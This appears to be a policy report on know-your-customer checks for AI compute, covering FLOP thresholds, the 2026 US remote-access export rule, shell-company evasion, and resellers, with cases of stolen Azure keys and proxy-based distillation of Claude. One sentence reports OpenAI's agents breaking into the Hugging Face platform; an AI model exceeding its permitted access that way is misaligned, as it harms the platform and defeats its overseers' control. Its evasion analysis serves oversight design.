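| Traffic with the internet | Little | A steady flow of questions and answers |

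The hardware order and rental hours come from billing records, which a customer can hardly falsify. Six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect the other data because it helps them run their service. The provider would use the order to identify clusters large enough for frontier training, ask those customers what they plan to do, and compare their answers with the machines' behavior. It would investigate further only if the two do not match or the data are unclear.

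Researchers have trained software to make such distinctions. One program, built on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing system, was 95% accurate at sorting AI jobs by ten types of model. The jobs in such studies were more uniform than those on a commercial cloud would be. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them reportable training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs. More than four-fifths of its alarms will be false, so the provider needs the customer's declaration and a human follow-up before it reports anyone.

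A customer can also disguise a run, for example by leaving chips partly idle or using unusual number formats. This wastes expensive computing time, which will deter a business more than a government.

Reinforcement learning further complicates the distinction between training and inference. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it based on how well it does. The attempts are inference, so part of the run can look like an ordinary service, except that it has no outside users. Heim and colleagues' confidence in telling training from inference applies to the first stage, pretraining on huge bodies of text, and to large-scale inference.

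### Counting the operations

To find out whether a customer has passed the threshold, the provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the time. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer that rents 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

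60,000 × 990 trillion × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

At that rate, the customer would pass a threshold of 10²⁶ around day 57. Egan and Heim's warnings would come around days 29 and 46, which leaves the provider time to finish its checks.

Heim and colleagues' own figure for this cluster is 10²⁶, which implies a chip speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second. Two good-faith counts of the same cluster can thus differ by more than half. The H100 also runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit numbers can double the count without doubling the useful work. A rule therefore has to specify how to count operations. The export-control measure, TPP, avoids the second problem because it adjusts for the length of the numbers.

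Utilization is the other uncertain figure. A provider can first assume 100%, which gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ here, and ignore any customer still under the threshold. For the rest, it can measure utilization from the chips' built-in counters, memory traffic or power use.

The sum covers everything the customer did on the machines, including experiments and failed runs. Egan and Heim note that total use during development can be two to four times what the final training run takes, so a customer's total is an upper limit on the computing power used to train any one model.

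### Privacy and trade secrets

The basic scheme uses names, bills and machine data that the provider already has, though customers may still object that a provider that inspects them will spy on them. European privacy law mostly protects people rather than companies, but the identity documents of owners and directors are personal data, so the provider has to keep them secure and limit their use.

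Trade secrets are a harder problem. AI companies usually hide the size of their training runs from competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A cloud company knows how many chips its customer rents, and if it passes that figure to a government, the figure could leak from there too. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most records themselves and hand them over only when there is a suspected violation, a lawful request or a run large enough to require a report.

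Foreign customers may also worry that an American KYC scheme would give the US government another way to access their data. In 2022, the government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some information with the US government under an agreement.

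They also hope that confidential computing will help. With this method, the hardware keeps code and data hidden even from the provider. The chip can issue a signed statement, for example that the customer ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Developers had not fully proven the method for such purposes in 2024. It would not defeat KYC, because the provider would still know who rented the chips and for how long.

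### Small providers and rival clouds

Complying with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. If compute providers faced similar costs, the largest could bear them most easily and smaller ones might leave the market. Egan and Heim respond that the threshold would keep the scheme small, because only a few large providers could serve customers above it. Heim and colleagues still see a risk that regulation will entrench the biggest companies, and they want government bodies to help supply the tools for free.

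The reply is convincing for a high threshold but less so for a low one. The customer in the calculation above needed 60,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in eight weeks. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ in the same period would take only 6,000 chips, which many more providers can supply. Even so, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that customer would spend about $16 million. An ownership check would cost little relative to a contract of that size, but continuously analyzing the customer's machines would be expensive for a small firm.

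The large providers have a different problem, because they compete with some of the customers they would be checking. Google and Amazon supply computing power to Anthropic and also build their own models. A cloud company could use KYC as an excuse to delay a rival, or pass what it learns to its own researchers. Neither set of proposals covers these abuses in much detail. The obvious safeguards are objective rules set by the government, a quick appeals process, and a ban on the compliance team sharing customer information with the company's AI developers.

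Heim and colleagues worry more about the opposite danger, collusion. Cloud companies have invested billions in some of their largest customers and profit when those customers advance quickly, so they have a reason to underreport. The conflict is complete when a company trains models in its own data centers, because it is then both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues suggest remedies that include spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, licenses for providers, limits on the closest partnerships and direct inspection of in-house data centers. The Bank of Boston episode suggests that such measures need a regulator willing to impose fines.

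### Training spread over several sites

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split theirs into smaller ones to avoid the report, a crime called structuring. An AI developer could similarly stay below a reporting threshold for computing power by dividing a training run among several data centers or renting from one provider after another.

If one provider owns all the sites, it can add up a customer's use across them. It can also notice a cluster that is suspiciously large for the rental period. For example, a customer that rents 60,000 chips for only 40 days stays under 10²⁶ operations by the calculation above, but few projects other than frontier training need a cluster that size.

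When the sites belong to different companies, the companies have to compare customers, but openly exchanging customer lists would expose business secrets and might break competition law. A technique called private set intersection lets them find shared customers without exchanging readable lists. Each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key, and the other provider scrambles the result again with its own key. The final code is the same whichever key is applied first, so a customer on both lists produces a match, and the rest of the lists stay unreadable. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which Egan and Heim see as a hopeful precedent.

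The matching works only if both providers hold the same identifier. A developer that rents through two shell companies will escape detection unless each provider has found the real owner, so catching this kind of evasion depends mostly on the ownership check. Egan and Heim expected help from a new federal rule that required companies to disclose their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

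Heim and colleagues also argued that a well-placed threshold would make it impractical to split training among providers. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, an evader would therefore need more than ten providers, each with many free chips. But with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, three providers would be enough to train a dangerous model that takes only 2 × 10²⁶, and one would be enough if the model takes less than 10²⁶.

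### Is compute still a sign of capability?

That possibility became much more realistic on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan (2026) published internal data on the training of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into an AI platform in July.

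Better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing power. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithmic improvements, and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data. Models on both sides of a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, and the threshold misses more of the capable ones. Egan and Heim anticipated this and therefore wanted the threshold revised regularly.

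Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may well be the strongest. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods have cut the requirement by about a factor of three. By those figures, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. These are an outsider's estimates, but they fit the statement as well as the more alarming reading does.

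Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, about half the GPT-4 level at which Egan and Heim would have started. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days after he spoke weakens his first point. His second concerns safety obligations for developers, which cost much more than proving one's identity to a cloud company. The case for a low KYC threshold is therefore stronger than the case for applying every AI rule at the same level.

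Another option is to count all the computing power a company uses over a period, not just what goes into one model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. If that is roughly right, total compute is a good indicator of which companies are advancing fastest, even when each of their models takes little compute to train. A provider's billing records already contain its share of that total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job by type and chip-hours for auditors to check. Cloud bills would give auditors an independent figure to compare with the logs.

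A yearly total would still miss a small group that copies published methods. backslashN raises this concern about proposals to slow AI development, which often assume that monitors need to watch only the largest clusters. That assumption fails if a modest cluster can produce a dangerous model. Training compute also doesn't capture everything that makes a finished model dangerous. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power at run time. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, so a customer that rents a large cluster to run someone else's powerful model could avoid the full checks.

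As the computing power needed to train dangerous models falls, know-your-customer (KYC) checks become less useful for detecting those models. This has much less effect on their other purpose, finding out whether a customer is a front for a military buyer. Egan and Heim's tiered version serves that second purpose better than a single threshold, because every cloud customer would pass a light identity check and the full investigation would start only above the threshold. If someone trained a dangerous model on a small cluster, investigators would at least have a verified name to start from.

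## What do cloud providers have to check now, and how well do such checks work?

American law has no general know-your-customer rule for computing power like the one Egan and Heim proposed. Cloud providers check names and payment cards to prevent fraud, and sanctions law forbids them to serve listed people and companies. Since November 19, 2026, an export rule has also required companies that rent out large numbers of American AI chips abroad to know whether a customer's ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

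### Why renting a chip was not an export

For years BIS held that renting out remote use of a computer was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The customer sends data and receives results, while the controlled machine stays where it is. BIS treated hosted software the same way, as long as the foreign user could not download it or receive its code.

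The position mattered little for AI until October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A company in Shanghai could then no longer import a cluster of Nvidia's best chips, but it could lawfully rent the same chips in Singapore or Virginia. BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025 by warning that providers might need a license if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the trained model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the rules still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

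### The 2024 proposal

The first attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was a cybersecurity measure. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks in the SolarWinds attack, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The work stalled when the industry objected. President Biden's executive order on AI revived it in October 2023 and added concerns about AI training, and Commerce published a proposal covering both orders in January 2024.

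The proposal called for each provider to run a Customer Identification Program, which would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify the account's beneficial owners. The provider would also report to Commerce when it learned that a foreign customer, renting directly or through a reseller, was going to train a large AI model. The report would give the expected amount of computing power, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. If Commerce found a threat, it could use "special measures" to make the provider close an account or refuse to open one.

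Much of the report would have relied on what the customer told the provider. Allison and Triolo point out that a provider usually cannot see how a customer tests its models for safety or whether someone has broken into the customer's systems. A customer with something to hide would have been the least likely to answer truthfully, and the provider could not have checked the answers independently.

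Allison and Triolo also doubted the legal foundation. Both executive orders relied on the International Economic Emergency Powers Act, a 1970s law that also supports American sanctions, and some legal scholars already thought presidents were overusing it. Allies also objected, and a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the reports would endanger trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo thought these complaints were unlikely to stop the plan, since only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the largest models. Like Heim and colleagues, they preferred reporting through the developer's own government, with cloud companies confirming only that a report exists.

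Commerce hoped to issue final rules before the end of 2024 but did not. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the training reports, but left the 2021 order on customer identity in place. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule since, so it does not require any cloud company to run a Customer Identification Program.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could control remote access to restricted items as well as their shipment.

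### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS made the new rule under existing export law. It still regulates the movement of chips, but a license can now depend on who will log in to them. This legal mechanism is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. The same ultimate-parent test already applies to direct chip sales. "Knowledge" keeps its broad meaning, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking about its buyer's customers.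 BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership.

A significant volume is anything above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips concerned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out three features that stop an operator from avoiding the threshold too easily:

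- The count covers one data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- A change of use can require a license. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, that switch needs a license even though no chip has moved. It does not matter whether the present owner took part in the original export.
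- American chips remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

A hypothetical operator in Malaysia owns 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips and rents 500 of them to the research arm of a Chinese car maker. At about 15,800 TPP each, the 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, and the operator needs no license for the rental. A Singaporean company then asks for 400 chips, and the operator discovers that the company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Together the two customers would use 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. BIS describes the threshold in one place as computing power supplied to "companies" and in another as power supplied to "an entity", which leaves some doubt about whether the two customers should be combined. It would be safer for the operator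 to count them together and apply for a license before accepting the second customer.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. This standard is more lenient than the one for a Chinese company that wants to own advanced chips in Malaysia, and it matches the one that the January 2026 rule set for shipping H200s to China.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat to block an operator's next delivery of chips is probably BIS's strongest means of pressure on a foreign company whose chips arrived lawfully. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reasonable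 argument that they did nothing wrong.

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this license requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer still comes under the remote-access control. The first order of advanced chips by a new Singaporean company with an obscure owner, as Megaspeed was when Nvidia reviewed it, would now need a license, whatever the seller knew about its ownership.

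### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the H200's 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, fewer than 400 chips are enough to reach the threshold.

If the customer uses 40% of the H200's 990 trillion operations per second, a reasonable share for large training runs, the whole cluster manages:

760 × 990 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

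At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common regulatory threshold for frontier models, would take about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years. Even at full speed it would take more than four years. The license threshold therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. It also covers many ordinary businesses, such as a Chinese company that runs a popular chatbot for users in Southeast Asia. BIS intended this, because it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models.

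BIS has set its limit for Chinese customers' remote access at less than half of what it considered a low-risk yearly purchase for other buyers 22 months earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has now formally rescinded, had an exemption for small quantities that let a buyer outside the restricted countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license (Faegre Drinker, 2025). That is about 1,700 H200s.

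Still, a company could stay just under the threshold, with 760 H200s, and train a model like DeepSeek-V3 if it accepted a delay. That model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was among the strongest with public weights when it was released in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H200. A cluster of that size comes to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold, so a Chinese company would now need a license to rent it abroad. But 760 H200s would deliver the same number of chip-hours in about five months. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting the 760 chips for a year would cost about $13 million.

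TPP measures the speed of the hardware, so under the BIS rule a customer can rent 750 H200s for one month or ten years and remain equally far below the limit. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counts operations, so a customer's total would rise for as long as the customer kept using the hardware.

### What the threshold does not count

The rule adds up chips only within one data center or a group of linked data centers. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,500, without any operator exceeding the threshold. Each operator would know only its own share. The table shows how long the training would take at 40% utilization if the ten sites could divide the work perfectly.

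| Size of training run | One site with about 760 H200s | Ten such sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 38 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 months | 38 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10.5 years | 13 months |

The right-hand column is too optimistic for pretraining, because slow connections between cities would leave the chips idle much of the time. It is more accurate for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions, running many small experiments, or generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning. If the customer connects the sites over the internet with its own software, BIS might regard them as linked, but the operators may never learn of the connection. Private set intersection could reveal that the operators share a customer, if they agreed to use it.

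The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and in export law an in-country transfer is a change of use or user inside a foreign country. A server that stays in Virginia is not exported when someone in Shanghai logs in. The BIS (2026) press release likewise describes the problem as one of data centers in third countries. The 2024 proposal would have covered American data centers, and the Remote Access Security Act could too.

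A further exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, and companies such as ByteDance build both. An operator that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's description or check it against the machines' activity. The signs that distinguish training from inference help only partly, because recommender systems also need training.

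The remote-access control depends on the customer's nationality, so it does little about dangerous work by customers from countries it doesn't cover. A criminal group with a front company in Brazil could rent a cluster of any size to train a model for hacking, and the control would not require the operator to ask what the cluster was for.

### What finance shows about identity checks

The control depends on how accurately the operator identifies who owns the customer. Banks and other financial firms have been making this check for decades, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

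The best-known test is *Global Shell Games* (2012), an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman on corporate service providers, firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to collect proof of a client's identity, because companies with untraceable owners are one of the main tools for laundering money and evading sanctions. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company and valued confidentiality. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries and varied the contents at random. Some invented clients came from low-risk countries such as Norway, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra payment for anonymity.

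Forty-eight percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules made providers no more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay more made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Providers answered apparent terrorist financiers less often, but many who replied to a suspicious client asked for no more than they would have asked of an ordinary one. Providers in tax havens, which had come under strong international pressure to regulate the trade, followed the standards better than those in the United States and Britain.

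The experiment measured first replies, so some incorporation providers may have asked for documents later, before registering a company. Although it is more than a decade old, its main finding is directly relevant to cloud providers, because an evader would use an anonymous company to hide from an ownership check. If a Chinese developer can buy such a company in a country that BIS does not restrict, the cloud provider may find only a clean registration and a local director. The Treasury's 2025 decision to exempt American companies from disclosing their owners makes the United States a convenient place to buy one.

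Estimates of recovered money are bleaker. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that criminal proceeds worldwide total about $3 trillion a year, of which authorities recover about $3 billion, or 0.1%. It puts businesses' compliance spending at about $300 billion, or $100 for each dollar recovered. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had earlier estimated that authorities seized about 0.2% of the money laundered in 2009. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) found a higher share in the European Union, where governments ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

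These ratios show that financial checks seldom lead to confiscation, but they are weak evidence about whether the checks prevent crime. If a bank turns away a drug trafficker, who then has to pay a launderer a large commission, the checks have made crime less profitable, but no recovered money appears in the statistics. The total amount of criminal money is also a rough guess. Recovery is the wrong measure for checks on computing power, since nobody can confiscate a training run after the customer has downloaded the model. A useful measure is how often barred customers that try to rent a large cluster fail to get one.

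A front company's chance of finding a seller depends heavily on the number of sellers. A client refused by one corporate service provider can write to thousands of others. If each seller independently fails to spot a front company 22% of the time, the experiment's figure for replies that requested no documents, the chance that at least one of three sellers accepts it is 53%. With five sellers the chance is 71%, and with twenty it is over 99%. To keep it below 10% with five sellers, each could fail only about 2% of the time.

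Having few sellers therefore helps, but only if nearly all of them are careful, and only the very top of the market has so few. Few companies can rent out the 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example, but many can supply 95 servers. BIS set the threshold so low that the duty also covers small operators in many countries, where the market looks more like the one that Findley and colleagues tested.

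Selling compute differs from finance in two other ways. A training run lasts weeks or months, so an operator that missed something at the start has time to notice it and cut the customer off. But the contracts are far larger, and the experiment suggests that sellers become less careful when a client offers more money. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed were reportedly worth $12 billion. A sales team has much more reason to overlook a strange owner in a deal that size than a company agent has for a thousand-dollar fee.

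BIS could settle part of this question cheaply by repeating the experiment on cloud providers. Its staff could pose as new customers with warning signs, such as a parent company that changed hands last week. They would ask for 800 chips and record which providers ask who owns the business. The results would show which providers to inspect first, and providers that expected such tests would have a reason to train their sales staff.

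### The quarrel over the rule

The industry's first objection is lost business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. A delayed contract may still go ahead under a license, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running their finished models abroad.

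*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia also warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), which quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". But a revenue share is a poor measure of risk. A provider with $1 billion in sales could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and still comply. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 28,000 chips for a year, or 37 times the number of H200s at which BIS requires a license.

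The way the government made the rule has drawn criticism too. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Commerce also put the rule into force without first inviting comments, which Johnson says the 2018 export law allows. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment, and recommends that operators consider separating the computing power they rent to restricted customers from the rest. This separation is sensible for a company that wants to comply, but it would also help one that wants to stay below the threshold at every site.

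China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The new license requirements also burden the five countries they cover, whose companies now need American permission to build data centers that have nothing to do with China. In addition, BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments a reason to help with ownership checks, but also to look for other suppliers.

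Those who want stricter rules can cite BIS's own argument that rented computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If that is so, it is hard to justify a limit that a customer can exceed tenfold by using ten operators. The exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case licensing are open to the same criticism. AIAIAI.FYI reports, citing SemiAnalysis data, that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be about a million chips, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server. A Chinese developer that cannot rent abroad may still be able to use smuggled chips at home, so the remote-access control will work much better if the checks on chip sales work too.

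The objection about cost applies most to small operators, and the one about evasion to customers that split their orders among operators. BIS could address both by requiring a short report instead of lowering the threshold. Operators would report the ultimate parent and chip count of every restricted customer with more than, say, 100 chips. They already need these facts to determine whether they need a license. BIS could then add up each customer's orders across all operators and investigate only the few with large totals.

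## What can resellers and model hosts do when they cannot see the end user?

A data center operator can correctly identify a customer's ultimate parent company and still not know who is using its chips, because the customer may be renting them to someone else. Companies that resell access to a finished model have the same problem. It is worst for websites that let anyone download a model and run it privately.

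### Who sees what

A compute reseller rents chips from a cloud company and rents them out again under its own brand. The cloud company knows who the reseller is and can measure how heavily each machine is used, but usually doesn't know who is using it.

A model reseller does the same with access to a model. Some are routers, which offer many developers' models through one account and forward each request to the model the customer chose. The developer receives the request text under the router's account, so thousands of people can look like one customer. A developer may see even less when its model runs on another company's cloud. OpenAI may limit its more permissive cybersecurity models on third-party platforms for this reason, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

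A model host, such as Hugging Face, stores models and datasets that other people upload, usually for anyone to download. The host can examine the files, but neither the host nor the developer can see what a model does on someone else's machine.

| Middle firm | What the supplier sees | What the middle firm sees | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reseller | The reseller's account, the chips it rents and their activity | Each customer's name, payments and logins | The reseller can drop one customer; the cloud company can drop the reseller |
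| Model reseller or router | The text of requests, under one account | Customer accounts, payments and usually the text | The reseller can drop one customer; the developer can drop everyone behind the account |
| Model host | Little more than the number of downloads | The uploader's account, the files and some data on downloaders | The host can stop new downloads; nobody can recall existing copies |

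Suppose one of a router's 10,000 customers keeps asking a model for help with malware. The developer can refuse each request, but to block that customer it must rely on the router or cut off the other 9,999 as well. The router can help by attaching a stable code, which need not reveal a name, to each customer's requests. The developer can then see that forty suspicious requests came from the same customer and ask the router to investigate.

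### The foreign-reseller clause

A US rule proposed in January 2024, which never took effect, would have made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers' checks on customers' identities. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Department of Commerce explained that hackers rent servers briefly and then move on. If they rented through a foreign reseller that kept no record of them, investigators had no one they could legally require to identify them.

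The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), listed in AGORA, an online database of AI laws, would have required a cloud company to make every foreign reseller keep a written identification program to the same standard as the company's own. The reseller would have had to verify each foreign customer before opening an account, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The cloud company would have had to certify each reseller's program to Commerce every year, provide a copy within ten calendar days if Commerce asked, and notify Commerce before supplying a new foreign reseller. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, cloud companies would have had up to a year to put the programs in place.

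A cloud company with evidence that a reseller was not running its program, or was not trying in good faith to prevent malicious cyber activity, would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would then have had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problems, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of abuse. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in export law.

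The clause had two weaknesses. It gave the reseller no fixed period to fix problems, so a cloud company could have delayed the 30-day deadline by accepting repeated promises of improvement. It also did little about resellers that buy from other resellers. Commerce's explanation describes a foreign reseller as one with an account directly at the American cloud company. If a reseller in Dubai sold capacity to a smaller one in Tbilisi, the Dubai firm would have had to identify the Tbilisi firm, but the clause did not clearly require anyone to identify the Tbilisi firm's customers.

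In response to an earlier notice, some companies had told the Department of Commerce that skilled hackers would evade any identity check and that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) also mentions the risk of customers moving, since no American ally had announced similar requirements. But suppliers are well placed to insist on checks because resellers cannot operate without them. Even without the rule, cloud companies can require the same checks by contract, though each risks losing resellers to a less demanding competitor.

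### Two cases of resold access

Microsoft says its AI incident team noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen access key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to genuine customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who had left them exposed on a public platform. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the network behind the abuse, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139, into creators who built the tools, providers who sold them in tiers, and users who made the images.

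Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, expected the seizure to help Microsoft learn how the group made money. The seizure also set members against one another, and several wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft also improved its safeguards and helped the affected customers secure their accounts.

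Checking the account holders' identities would not have prevented this abuse, because the accounts were genuine. Customers can protect their keys, and the supplier can look for use that does not fit an account's history.

Anthropic's case involved accounts that were fraudulent from the start. The company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using commercial proxy services to get around this restriction and collect Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and one proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

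That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because requests from many accounts were similar in content and, in DeepSeek's case, in timing and payment details. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and tightened verification for education, security-research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters used most.

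Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. Its post gives totals and a sample prompt but not the account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The resale market itself is easier to confirm. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

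Suppliers also earn money from customers they later ban. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, converts this to between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. The figure covers all violations, not only resale. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to fall, but warns that some customers will return through new accounts.

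### What suppliers can demand, and what it costs honest customers

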